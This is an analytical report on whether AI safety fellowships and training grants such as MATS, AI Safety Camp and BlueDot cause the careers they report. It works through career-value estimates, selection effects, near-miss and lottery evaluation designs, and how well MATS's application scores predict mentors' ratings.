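Those numbers are large for the size of the field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 620 full-time equivalents at technical safety organisations, growing by 21% a year. At that rate, the field adds about 130 technical posts a year, or one for every 15 to 19 fellows. The count is probably too low, since, as one researcher objected, it leaves out people who work on safety in universities and elsewhere without using the label. Even if the field were three times as large, there would be five or six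 fellows for each new post. Competition is less severe than these ratios suggest, because some people complete more than one fellowship, some return to a PhD, and departures free up other posts.

*AI safety undervalues founders* reports that applications from prospective fellows are growing 1.8-fold a year and those from prospective mentors 2.2-fold, while the number of safety researchers is growing only 1.25-fold. At these rates, fellow applications would grow almost sixfold in three years, while the number of researchers would only double. The paper concludes that the field needs more founders and training programmes. Its author helped build MATS and declares a conflict of interest. The same figures would also fit a shortage of jobs, in which case more training would only increase the number of people looking for one.

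The MATS interviews support the second reading for junior technical staff. Employers said they were short of senior people to supervise others, so they hired only candidates who needed little supervision. MATS trains junior researchers, so it had no obvious reason to play down the need for them. However, the study summarizes impressions, and MATS has not formally checked how well its similar 2024 report held up.

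Żurek finds shortages in several other roles. Research managers are hard to find, even though they don't need to be outstanding researchers. Organisations also struggle to hire experienced heads of operations, and only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety. She found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. She had been in the field for only four months, and she warns that much of her information comes from MATS and grantmakers at Coefficient Giving.

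An estimator should therefore use a lower s for a newcomer who hopes to run experiments than for an experienced manager moving in from another industry. The newcomer also takes up mentors' time, which is scarce. Suppose a mentor gives three hours a week for 12 weeks, which is 36 hours or 1.8% of a working year. If the mentor is worth 10 average researchers, as the Center for AI Safety assumes for professors in its model, this time is worth 0.18 QARYs. That is small compared with the engineer's 0.79 QARYs, but it would outweigh the engineer's gain if the engineer had only a few years left to do research.

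Newcomers are also the only source of future mentors. A person who needs supervision now may supervise four others in six years, which could make up for a low s at the start. Whether this matters depends on how long human researchers will be needed.

### If AI soon does the research

Y is normally the time to retirement. It is shorter if AI systems take over the research first. With everything else as before, the two examples compare like this:

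| QARYs gained | 3 years left | 15 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer with a better chance of entering | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| PhD student: starts six months earlier | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| PhD student: does better work | 0.24 | 1.20 |

The value of an earlier start is the same however much time is left, so it makes up a larger share of the total when time is short. The engineer's figure for the 3-year case is too high if the three years include the six months of training.

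Forecasts differ widely. Qureshi (2026) reports in *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* that Jack Clark of Anthropic puts the chance that AI research and development is automated by the end of 2028 at 60%. Todd, a co-founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also plans for longer scenarios, including a decades-long plateau in AI progress. Because the formula is proportional to Y, an estimator who is unsure can use the average of Y across scenarios. For example, a 60% chance of 3 years and a 40% chance of 15 gives an average of 7.8 years, or 0.41 QARYs for the engineer. The longer scenario contributes 6 of those 7.8 years, so 77% of the expected career value comes from it even though the shorter one is more likely.

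An estimator can easily count a short horizon twice, by choosing a high discount rate because advanced AI may come soon and then cutting Y for the same reason. At a rate of 20%, 15 years of research are worth 4.8 present years and 3 years are worth 2.4, so discounting already makes the longer career only twice as valuable as the shorter one, instead of five times.

Automation may also change q. The employers in the MATS interviews expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, and to put more weight on research taste, meaning the ability to pick promising questions and set priorities. They also reported that senior engineers use AI tools far better than junior ones, who often accept bad code. So a project that teaches someone to run standard experiments quickly may build a skill that soon loses value, while practice in choosing and scoping questions should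 stay useful for longer.

The horizon also affects whether a person should train or start work. If T years of full-time training raise the quality of someone's later work by a fraction g, and they produce nothing in the meantime, training pays when

$$g > \frac{T}{Y - T}$$

To make up for the time it takes, a year of training has to improve the later work by 7% if 15 years are left and by 50% if 3 years are left. A five-year PhD has to improve it by 50% with 15 years left, and can't make up for the lost time with only 3.

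80,000 Hours shifted its focus towards artificial general intelligence in 2025, arguing that there is a window to influence it before laws and norms are set. But in Qureshi's interview, Todd advises people to weigh their career stage against the urgency of the risks, and says not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline. A senior government official already has influence to use, while a new graduate loses little by building skills first. Todd also thinks many people can move into useful roles within months, with a short course, a portfolio project and a lot of conversations with possible employers. If he is right, long training grants need a stronger justification than they did a few years ago.

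### Moves into capabilities work

Good safety researchers have skills that also appeal to teams working to make AI systems more capable. If that work leads to dangerous systems sooner, a researcher who trains with safety funding and then joins one of these teams counts against the programme that funded them.

One of MATS's leaders has said that eight of its alumni work in safety for every one who works in capabilities. An earlier MATS survey found that 49% of alumni were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing independent alignment research, and 1.4% were working or interning on capabilities. The two figures may be based on different definitions of these groups, so they don't show that more alumni now go into capabilities work.

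With 8 safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, the programme does harm on balance if one capabilities researcher cancels the work of more than 8 safety researchers. The MATS leader thinks one probably cancels about 1/100 of a safety researcher's work, and could cancel 1/10. A defender of the programme argues that an extra researcher matters more on the safety side because that field is so much smaller. In the defender's made-up example, a programme adds 500 people each to a field of 10,000 capabilities researchers and a field of 1,000 safety researchers, which lowers the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. But the ratio is a poor measure of risk if the extra 500 capabilities researchers also leave less time to solve the safety problems.

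One commenter makes a more basic criticism of the job titles, arguing that methods for making today's models behave reliably can speed up capabilities without helping to control much more powerful systems. On that view, some of the people MATS counts as working on safety should be counted as working on capabilities. Another critic says that MATS's incentives favour general machine learning skill, because well-paid industry jobs attract the most applicants. The same critic says that half of recent participants couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk, a claim the MATS leader rejects. He agrees that many mentors now care more about carrying out research than about knowledge of safety strategy, but considers this an advantage. Neither side offers a measurement of what participants believe.

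The 8 to 1 ratio is also a gross figure, because it doesn't account for what would have happened without the fellowship. An engineer who would have joined a capabilities team anyway does no extra harm by joining one after a fellowship, and a fellowship that diverts such an engineer into safety both helps safety and takes a worker away from capabilities. If the company would have hired somebody equally good, the former fellow adds little to its progress, just as a safety researcher adds little in a post that an equally good candidate would have filled. An estimator who applies a low s to the safety jobs but counts the harm of every capabilities job in full will make the programme look worse than it is.

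## Do fellowships and training grants cause the careers they report?

Nearly everything that training programmes publish about their alumni is a gross figure, like MATS's ratio of 8 to 1. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes checked what 17 of them had published about their results. The 17 included MATS, AI Safety Camp, the Anthropic Fellows programme and BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses.

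| What a programme could publish | Programmes that do, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Results for a comparison group, such as rejected applicants | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |

The auditor counts at least $70 million in funding for programmes of this kind. Those that mention the counterfactual rely on asking participants what they would otherwise have done. Some of the highest placement rates appear only in promotional material. LASR Labs reports its 90% rate in recruitment posts, and the Talos Fellowship reports its 70% rate (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations.

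The audit covers only public information. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without sharing the results. Those investigations may be good, but nobody outside the funder can check or learn from them.

### A high placement rate without any effect

A selection effect is a difference in outcomes that comes from who was chosen, not from what the programme did for them. Imagine a fellowship that gives its fellows no useful skills, contacts or credentials. Of its 400 applicants, 100 are strong candidates who each have an 80% chance of working in AI safety 18 months later, whether or not they get a place. The other 300 each have a 20% chance. The organisers are good at spotting strong candidates and admit 50 people.

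| Applicants | Strong | Others | In safety jobs after 18 months | Placement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 admitted | 45 | 5 | 36 + 1 = 37 | 74% |
| Next 50 in the ranking | 40 | 10 | 32 + 2 = 34 | 68% |
| Remaining 300 | 15 | 285 | 12 + 57 = 69 | 23% |

The fellowship can truthfully advertise that 74% of its alumni work in AI safety, compared with only 29% of rejected applicants (103 of 350). This gap comes entirely from selection, though it would look like strong evidence of a large effect. Comparing alumni with the next 50 applicants is much fairer, because most of those applicants are also strong candidates. That reduces the gap to 6 percentage points, all of which still comes from selection.

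In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. An earlier call gave the same figure only for alumni who had graduated before 2025. Neither call gives a figure for people who did not take part. MATS made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or one in 18, and it has told applicants that its ideal candidate is motivated to pursue a career in AI safety. Because MATS selects people partly for wanting a safety career, the share of its alumni working in the field would be high whether the programme did little or a great deal for them.

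### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, where newcomers do research in teams, has had more outside scrutiny than the other programmes, although its budget is only $60,000 to $300,000 a year. The organisers commissioned the research firm Arb to assess it. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) tried to estimate how many participants became safety researchers but would not have joined the field without the camp.

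Holton and Yagudin followed 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Of these, 21 had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project or work that grew out of it. Holton and Yagudin then excluded people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might well have published anyway. That left 8 people who had plausibly changed direction after the camp. They also surveyed participants from all the camps, and 24 replied, about a tenth of them. Four respondents called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking.

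Holton and Yagudin estimated a conversion rate of 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence. Assuming 100 participants a year, they calculated a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher, and gave $12,000 to $30,000 as their headline range. The lower end combines the small budget with the 5% rate, and the upper end the large budget with the 10% rate. So the headline range assumes that a camp with more money also converts more people, which may be true, but they didn't measure this.

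They also mention a more conservative rate. If nobody who ignored the survey was converted, the camp converted 4 of 249 people, or 1.6%. The cost then rises sharply:

| Evidence | Rate | Cost per new researcher, $60,000 budget | Cost per new researcher, $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| First publication after the camp (21 of 101) | 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,000 |
| Called the camp pivotal (4 of 24 replies) | 16.7% | $3,600 | $18,000 |
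| Plausibly changed direction (8 of 101) | 7.9% | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| Called it pivotal, counting silence as "no" (4 of 249) | 1.6% | $37,000 | $187,000 |

Holton and Yagudin found that the Long-Term Future Fund's grants for learning safety research cost about $53,000 per person per year. The camp looks cheaper at most of these rates, but not at 1.6% with the larger budget. The comparison is rough because the camp usually reaches people earlier in their careers, and they may need one of those grants next.

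The 1.6% is probably too low, since some of the 225 people who didn't reply may also have changed direction because of the camp. The 7.9% could be too high or too low. It comes from only 101 people, so chance alone could produce it if the true rate were anywhere from about 4% to 15%. A larger problem is that Holton and Yagudin had to judge from each person's history whether the camp had changed their career. Someone with no research record who reads about AI safety, applies to a camp and later publishes a paper looks the same whether or not the camp mattered. They acknowledge this. They also assume that more safety research is good.

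Arb's directors are alumni of the camp and have friends among its participants. Holton carried out the investigation independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication. Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb, was one of the respondents who called the camp pivotal. With only four such replies (five elsewhere in the assessment), adding or removing one changes the survey's rate by a quarter. Holton did publish the unflattering 1.6%, and wrote that he had expected almost everyone to already be on a path into the field and was surprised by how many seemed not to be.

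### What MATS alumni say

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, which had a 46% response rate, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. But someone who thinks there was a 20% chance that the paper depended on MATS could reasonably choose "possibly", while "probably" means more than 50%. In the same survey, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

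If everyone who replied answered the question, the 78% represents 36% of all alumni. The 78% would hold for all alumni only if those who didn't reply would have given the same answer at the same rate. Alumni with a paper and a good job are probably more willing to fill in a survey from the programme that helped them. They may also give the programme too much credit, because they remember their mentor's help but can't observe the career they would have had without it.

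Alumni's answers about money suggest that they were strongly motivated. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. In an earlier survey by MATS, 35% said the same, and the average alumnus would have accepted $2,160 a month. The auditor of the 17 programmes infers that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but the answers show only that many alumni didn't need the stipend, and those alumni may still have needed the mentor. MATS drew the more limited conclusion and cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for winter 2023–24, which let it admit about 18 more people.

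At the start of that winter's programme, MATS also asked its 63 scholars what they would most likely have been doing without it. About 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said alignment research with a mentor, 21% said non-alignment work at a technology company, and 13% said taking classes. So more than a third expected to do alignment research that winter anyway. For them, the benefit of MATS would have to come from doing better work or getting a job sooner. These answers are more useful than the later surveys in one respect, because the scholars gave them before they knew how their careers would turn out.

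A newer survey from the third quarter of 2025 has 123 respondents, roughly a quarter of all alumni. MATS warns that they are mostly engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. For the 106 respondents whose cohort MATS could match to its application data, a table implies that about 95% worked at an AI safety organisation, but the written summary gives 50% to 80% or more. The same table puts about 81% at a frontier AI company, so either most respondents are counted in both groups or the coding contains a mistake. Neither percentage is safe to quote without the definitions of the two groups.

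Respondents also said how MATS had helped them, most often naming better research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). In its own summary, however, MATS reports that people mostly name connections and the CV, and name skills less often. The discrepancy matters because a stronger CV helps the alumnus but not necessarily the field.

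### One course, two very different costs

BlueDot Impact's 2022 alignment course shows how much a programme's reported results depend on which alumni it counts. BlueDot received 450 applications, offered 342 places and spent about £440 per student, or £150,000 in total. It estimated from the applications that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. It later looked at everyone's online profiles and found that 123 were, an increase of 105.

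Dividing the total cost by 105 gives about £1,400 for each person who entered the field. But 85 of the 105 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. If we count only these 20, the cost is about £7,500 each. That figure leaves out any benefit to the 85, who said the course had helped them find good roles sooner. It also credits the course with everything that happened to the 20 afterwards, in years when AI became much more prominent and many people took an interest in its risks without taking a course.

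BlueDot could have learned more by searching for the 108 applicants it didn't offer a place to. If 10% of them had also moved into AI safety, the 105 would look impressive, but if 30% had, most of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

Some alumni appear in more than one programme's results. In one researcher's hand-compiled dataset of 647 alumni and current participants from nine fellowships, 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. When one of them gets a job, two or three programmes can each report it as a placement.

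The audit led at least one organisation to publish more. ML4Good, which runs about 12 AI safety bootcamps a year at around €30,000 each, released an impact assessment that it had written for a funding application. The assessment gives the survey's response rate, tries to estimate results for people who didn't respond, and includes the full cost per outcome. ML4Good chose its measures of success before it surveyed the alumni. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good plans to include one for its next cohort. Applicants who were interviewed but rejected would be a suitable group, since a typical bootcamp interviews about 40 people and admits 20.

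Funders haven't supplied the missing evidence. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which supports programmes that bring people into AI safety, gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. In a retrospective on a recent call for proposals from organisations that help people into effective careers, Coefficient Giving estimated that each dollar would create about $5,500 of social benefit. It calls the numbers early and uncertain. They are forecasts from its own cost-effectiveness estimates, which cover about 85% of the money it recommended, and they don't measure what the grants achieved. Coefficient Giving also noted that applicants differ widely in how they monitor outcomes, and it is considering a project to set clearer standards.

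### Comparing people on either side of the threshold

Programmes could get much better evidence by comparing the applicants they narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected. This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that applicants just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike. If the threshold is 70, and applicants who scored 71 go on to have different careers from those who scored 69, the programme is the likely reason.

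Suppose a fellowship scores applicants from 0 to 100 and accepts everyone with 70 or more. An analyst first collects the scores as they stood on the day of the decision, then chooses an outcome that is visible for everyone, such as full-time work on AI safety 18 months later. The analyst plots the outcome against the score and fits one line to the rejected applicants and another to the accepted ones. The estimated effect is the size of the jump where the two lines meet the threshold:

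$$\text{Effect} = \lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid X = x] \; - \; \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid X = x]$$

Here X is the score, c is the threshold, and Y is the outcome, which equals 1 for a person in a safety job and 0 for anyone else. The first term is the placement rate as the score approaches the threshold from above, and the second is the rate as it approaches from below.

In an invented example, the rate among rejected applicants rises steadily from 30% at a score of 60 to 45% just below the threshold of 70. Among accepted applicants, it rises steadily from 57% at 70 to 72% at 80. If scores are evenly spread, the rate averages 64.5% for accepted applicants and 37.5% for rejected ones, a difference of 27 percentage points. Applicants with higher scores do better on both sides of the threshold, which accounts for 15 of those points. The other 12 are the jump from 45% to 57% at the threshold.

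If some people turn down their places, the analyst has to divide the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in participation. When 80% of those just above the threshold attend and nobody below it does, a 12-point jump in the outcome implies an effect of 12 / 0.8 = 15 points on those who attend.

The method fails if organisers adjust scores to get particular people in. An analyst can look for signs of this, such as unusually many applicants just above 70, or a jump at the threshold in something the programme couldn't have affected, like the number of earlier publications. If the two groups differed before the programme started, the later difference between them doesn't measure the programme's effect.

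The comparison also depends on what happened to rejected applicants. Near-miss applicants to one fellowship often get into another. The jump then measures how much better the first fellowship is than the second, which is what its funder needs to know, but it would understate the value of having fellowships at all. Rejection could also discourage people who would have carried on if they had never applied. The jump would then include this harm as well as the help to fellows, and overstate the benefit.

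Even a large jump may not add anybody to the field. Suppose 50 fellows and 50 near-miss applicants compete for the same 20 posts, and the fellowship changes the split from 10 each to 15 for the fellows and 5 for the others. The analyst would find an effect of 20 percentage points, although the same number of posts would have been filled without the fellowship. The share s in the career-value formula allows for this displacement, and estimating it requires asking employers. At the time of hiring, a manager could say who else they considered in the final round and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. None of the 17 programmes had published anything on this question.

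### What near-miss comparisons found elsewhere

Researchers have used near-miss comparisons in fields that resemble safety training. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) used one to study an early-career research grant in the Netherlands. As described earlier, narrow winners later received twice as much grant money as narrow losers. An early grant can therefore change a career even when the two groups were almost equally promising. But later grant money doesn't measure research quality, and the finding could mean that an early award mostly determines who receives later ones.

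A start-up accelerator is closer to a fellowship, since it admits founders in cohorts and gives them money, space and advice. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2018) studied one in Chile and found no evidence that cash and shared office space alone helped new companies, but companies that also received training in entrepreneurship did significantly better. If safety fellowships work in the same way, the stipend and office space may matter less than the mentoring. One accelerator for companies is only weak evidence, but a fellowship could compare the parts of its own programme in the same way.

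Other evidence suggests that rejection can affect people in opposite ways. In the NIH study mentioned earlier, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) found that junior scientists who narrowly missed a grant dropped out more often, but those who stayed did better than the narrow winners. Selection could again explain some of this, because the average of those who remain rises if the weakest near-misses quit. To test this, the researchers removed the weakest winners as well, and the remaining near-misses still had an advantage.

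A safety programme that runs its own study needs to include everyone who applied, and to count those who left the field as having no safety job. If it looked only at people still in the field, the rejected applicants could seem to have benefited from their rejection.

### Small cohorts, and a few exceptional people

Most safety cohorts are small, with about 30 people at ARENA and 12 to 16 at LASR Labs. If a programme compares 60 fellows with 60 applicants it narrowly rejected and finds placement rates of 55% and 45%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +28 percentage points, which is consistent with either a large effect or none.

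| True effect, from a base of 45% | People needed in each group if a lottery decides | People needed on each side of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 390 | about 1,550 |
| 20 points | about 95 | about 370 |

These numbers give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Regression discontinuity needs about four times as many people, because the analyst has to estimate where two sloping lines end and not just compare two averages. (The factor is exactly four when scores are evenly spread and the lines are straight.)

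No single programme will soon reach 1,550 on each side, but several could pool their data. The auditor recommends this, while accepting that pooled results would reveal little about any one programme. A small study is still worth having if its authors report the whole interval and don't present "no significant difference" as proof that the programme fails. An interval that excludes an effect of 40 percentage points would be useful to a funder, because placement rates of 80% or 90% might lead readers to imagine effects that large.

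A staff member at ML4Good raised a different objection. In their experience, the top three participants in a bootcamp of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. MATS similarly attributes most of its expected impact to its most promising applicants. A near-miss study compares the fifteenth candidate with the sixteenth, so it leaves out the top three.

The auditor replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference to applicants near the threshold. It may make the most difference to whether those applicants enter the field, but a small change for an exceptional person can still be worth more. Suppose a fellowship brings someone worth 10 average researchers into the field six months early. That adds the equivalent of 5 years of an average researcher's work. A marginal fellow worth 0.8 of an average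 researcher, with 15 years left to work and a chance of entering the field that rises by 12 percentage points, adds an expected 0.12 × 0.8 × 15, or about 1.4 years.

A near-miss study is therefore most useful to a funder who is deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60. A funder deciding whether the fellowship should exist at all also needs evidence about the top-ranked applicants. MATS may have some, because in winter 2023–24 its mentors chose their own scholars, and acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33% depending on the mentor. Some applicants with perfect scores on a programming test were rejected. An analyst could look for strong applicants who were rejected because they had picked a popular mentor, and compare them with similar applicants who got in. The two groups would still differ in what they wanted to study, so the comparison would be weaker than a near-miss study.

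### Kidd's defence of MATS

Kidd's main answer to the audit is that MATS aims to get talented people into AI safety as quickly as possible, even if some of them would have entered the field anyway. He argues that the best applicants would presumably go elsewhere if they had a better option, since MATS pays less and carries less prestige than a full-time job at a safety organisation. He also points to organisations that began at MATS. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research, which he leads, would not exist without MATS.

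His argument shows that fellows preferred MATS to their other options at the time, but not how long they would otherwise have taken to find a safety job. Someone might choose MATS over six more months of applications, even if they would have got the same job in the seventh month without it. The auditor pointed out that speed is easy to study, because analysts can measure the time from the decision to the first safety job for both fellows and near-misses. If fellows took 8 months on average and similar near-misses took 14, MATS would have evidence for the claim it most wants to make.

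Founders' stories are better evidence than an average placement rate in one way, because a founder can often explain exactly what the programme contributed, such as a co-founder or the first funding. But the stories are self-reported, and the programme chooses which ones to repeat.

Kidd also doubts that outsiders could do better than Coefficient Giving's private evaluations. He thinks that few people have the deep knowledge of safety research that evaluators would need, and that short-term measures could mislead because people still disagree about whether some well-known safety methods help at all. This is a good argument against judging a fellowship by its papers, but a weaker one against finding out what happened to rejected applicants, which requires no view about which research is best. Kidd would welcome an independent evaluator like GiveWell for AI safety, and says that MATS is preparing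 an updated impact analysis.

His objections to random admission are more practical. Mentors volunteer their time and want to work only with the best people, and MATS cannot make them accept anyone else. In the survey for winter 2023–24, 95% of mentors said that mentoring an additional scholar would take time away from their own projects. Kidd expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so he thinks each cohort matters. The most important results also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

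Programmes could still study past cohorts. This wouldn't change who gets in, and the 18 months have already passed for everyone who applied before early 2025. The programmes hold the old scores, and much of the information about later careers is on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. They would have to address privacy, because applicants supplied their details for selection, not research. They should also publish the definition of success and the planned analysis before anyone sees the results, so that a programme can't run the study privately and release it only if it came out well. Whoever records the outcomes should not know who was admitted.

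Mentors' choices make the threshold harder to find, because a programme with 100 mentors may have 100 different standards. But MATS centralised part of its process for summer 2026, so its largely experimental research track had a numerical threshold that no mentor controlled. MATS scored applicants on research skills (50% of the weight), technical skills (35%) and soft skills (15%). The top 600 or so could then apply to individual mentors, who ranked them.

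Crossing the threshold only gives an applicant the right to compete for an offer. About one in five of the 600 received one, and the proportion just above the threshold was probably much lower. If it was 5%, a fellowship that raised placement by 20 percentage points would raise the placement rate at the threshold by only 1 point, far too small to detect. The mentors' own rankings are more promising. An analyst could compare the last person each mentor made an offer to with the first person on that mentor's waiting list, then combine the results across mentors and cohorts.

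### A lottery among close candidates

A lottery would give clearer answers with fewer people. The organisers could admit the outstanding applicants, reject those who clearly aren't ready, and draw lots among the rest. For example, a fellowship with 60 places might admit the top 40 and draw the remaining 20 from the next 40. After five cohorts, it would have 100 people who won the draw and 100 who lost, enough to detect an effect of about 20 percentage points.

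There is a precedent in career training for evaluating programmes by choosing randomly among applicants. *Effective and scalable programs to facilitate labor market transitions for women* (Athey and Palikot, 2022) did this for two programmes in Poland that help women get technology jobs. One offered four months of individual mentoring from senior women in the industry, and the other was an online course that cost about $15 per person. Both had more applicants than places, so many women would have missed out however the organisers chose.

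How much a programme loses by running such a lottery depends on how much the middle candidates differ. In the example with 60 places, the draw would on average replace 10 fellows with people ranked slightly lower. If those people are 3% less promising, the programme loses the equivalent of 0.3 of a fellow per cohort, and if they are 30% less promising, it loses 3. The case for a lottery is therefore strongest where selectors can't reliably tell the candidates apart, which several people who have rated applicants believe is usual near the threshold.

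Some people think it is unfair to award places by chance at an important point in someone's career. A supporter replied that organisers could announce the rules in advance, and that a draw can be fairer than a ranking if small differences in scores are mostly noise. Organisers could also give those who lose the draw a certificate saying that they qualified for it, which would preserve some of the benefit for their CVs. But if employers treat the certificate as equivalent to a place, the study will measure only what people gain by attending, and not what the fellowship adds to a CV.

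Mentors would still have to agree to the lottery, but they wouldn't have to accept anyone they consider unsuitable. Each mentor could list the candidates they would be equally happy to supervise, and the organisers would pick at random from that list. A mentor who thinks the third and fourth candidates are very different could opt out.

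## How well can funders predict which people and projects will do well?

Funders lose little by choosing among close candidates by lottery if nobody can tell which of them is better. A funder who scores one applicant 8 and another 6 is predicting that the first will do better, and anyone who keeps the scores can later compare them with how the applicants did. Few funders have published such a comparison.

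### MATS's scores and its mentors' ratings

The most detailed data on people come from MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses of applications to five cohorts, dated 10 May and written to improve selection for autumn 2026. Its figures need some caution because it is unsigned, it does not appear on MATS's website, and its text sometimes contradicts its tables.

The analysis judges applications by how well they predict the mentors' opinions. Mentors rate each fellow during the programme on skill in the research area, execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* averages the four ratings and estimates how much of the variation between fellows one could have predicted from their applications:

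| Cohort | Fellows | Variance explained | Expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 8% | 9% |
| 8.0 | 67 | 34% | 14% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 26% | 17% |

According to the accompanying text, applications explain less than 25% of the variation in every cohort, but this is wrong for two of the three. The last column was added for this report. A statistical model with many inputs and few people will fit some of the variation by chance, and the analysis lists five inputs for the first cohort and nine for the others. So in the first cohort, the applications explained no more of the variation than chance would. A standard correction lowers the other two figures to about 24% and 12%.

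For the later cohorts, central reviewers also scored applicants on research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation. MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* found that these four scores alone explained 16% and 18% of the variance in two slightly different samples, while counts of skills that an AI model extracted from CVs explained only 5% and 6%. MATS's current system uses a fuller version of the AI model's assessment, which nobody has yet compared with mentors' ratings.

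According to MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, a randomly chosen accepted applicant had a higher coding test score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. But among the fellows, the correlation between test score and mentors' rating was −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 in the three cohorts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect positive one. MATS concludes that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

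Mentors' ratings are an imperfect measure of fellows' ability. MATS found that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in the four ratings, so mentors who like a fellow's work tend to score it highly on all four. Different mentors also rate different fellows, and some are presumably stricter than others. Even a perfect measure of ability would therefore leave much of the variance in ratings unexplained.

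### The applicants who never started

All these correlations leave out the people MATS rejected, and this makes applications look less informative than they are. Suppose that across all applicants a score has a correlation of r = 0.5 with how well they would do, so it explains 25% of the variance. The fellowship admits the top tenth by score. Everyone admitted now has a high score, so differences in score can explain little of the difference in performance. The correlation among those admitted is

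$$r_{\text{admitted}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

Here u is the spread of scores among the admitted divided by the spread among all applicants. If scores follow a bell curve, admitting the top tenth gives u ≈ 0.41 and a correlation of 0.23. Among those admitted, the score appears to explain about 5% of the variance, although it still predicts outcomes across all applicants as well as before.

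MATS's data show a similar drop. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* found that an applicant ranked by at least one mentor had a higher combined score than an unranked applicant 82% of the time across the whole pool, but only 68% of the time among those who had passed the earlier stages. Part of this gap has another cause, which is that low-scoring applicants never reached the mentors and so could not be ranked. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found almost no correlation between the combined score and results on an outside test, but all 87 test-takers had already cleared several thresholds.

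A second distortion affects the coding test. MATS didn't admit people on that test alone, so someone who got in with a low score probably had another strength, such as an impressive research record. Fellows who were weaker at coding would then tend to be stronger at research, which could produce a zero or slightly negative correlation even if coding ability helps.

So the data support a narrower conclusion than MATS draws. Among admitted applicants, a higher coding score did not predict better work. But without the test, MATS might admit people who code much worse than any past fellow, and its data can't show how they would do. To find out, MATS would have to track rejected applicants, as a near-miss study does.

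Even a weak prediction is useful for choosing a group, but it is much less useful for choosing between two finalists. If applicants' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with their later performance, the top-scoring tenth would on average perform 0.9 standard deviations above the mean of the applicant pool. But if two finalists' scores differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, the higher scorer has only a 53% chance of doing better. MATS similarly thinks that selectors can hope to spot people who are unlikely to succeed, but that detailed ranking within the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

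### One researcher's memory of 60 newcomers

Many judgements about people are based on less information than an application contains. In LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), an anonymous senior researcher rated 60 junior people they had first met before 2021, all of whom already cared about AI safety at the time. The researcher used a ten-point scale to score how promising each person had seemed at that first meeting and how promising they seemed now, often after an online search. The average change was 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 1.37.

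The average change of 0.05 suggests that the researcher was neither too generous nor too harsh overall, though with 60 people the true average could be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.4. The average doesn't show whether the researcher could tell newcomers apart, because someone who gave all 60 the same middling score might also have had an average change of about zero.

The 1.37 is more informative, but its meaning depends on how widely the scores varied. If the scores had the same standard deviation s at both dates, and r is the correlation between early and later scores, then

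$$1.37^2 = 2s^2(1 - r)$$

The correlation is 0.58 if s = 1.5, which would be impressive for a single meeting, but 0.06 if s = 1, which would mean the first impressions were nearly worthless. The researcher didn't report s, but said most scores were between 5 and 8, which is compatible with either value.

The researcher also reconstructed the early scores from memory, knowing how people had turned out, and so doesn't take the result too seriously. Hindsight probably made the early scores closer to the later ones than scores recorded at the time would have been. Even so, the two people who now seemed most promising had early scores of "somewhat above average" and "below average". A funder looking for exceptional people might worry more about those two scores than about the standard deviation.

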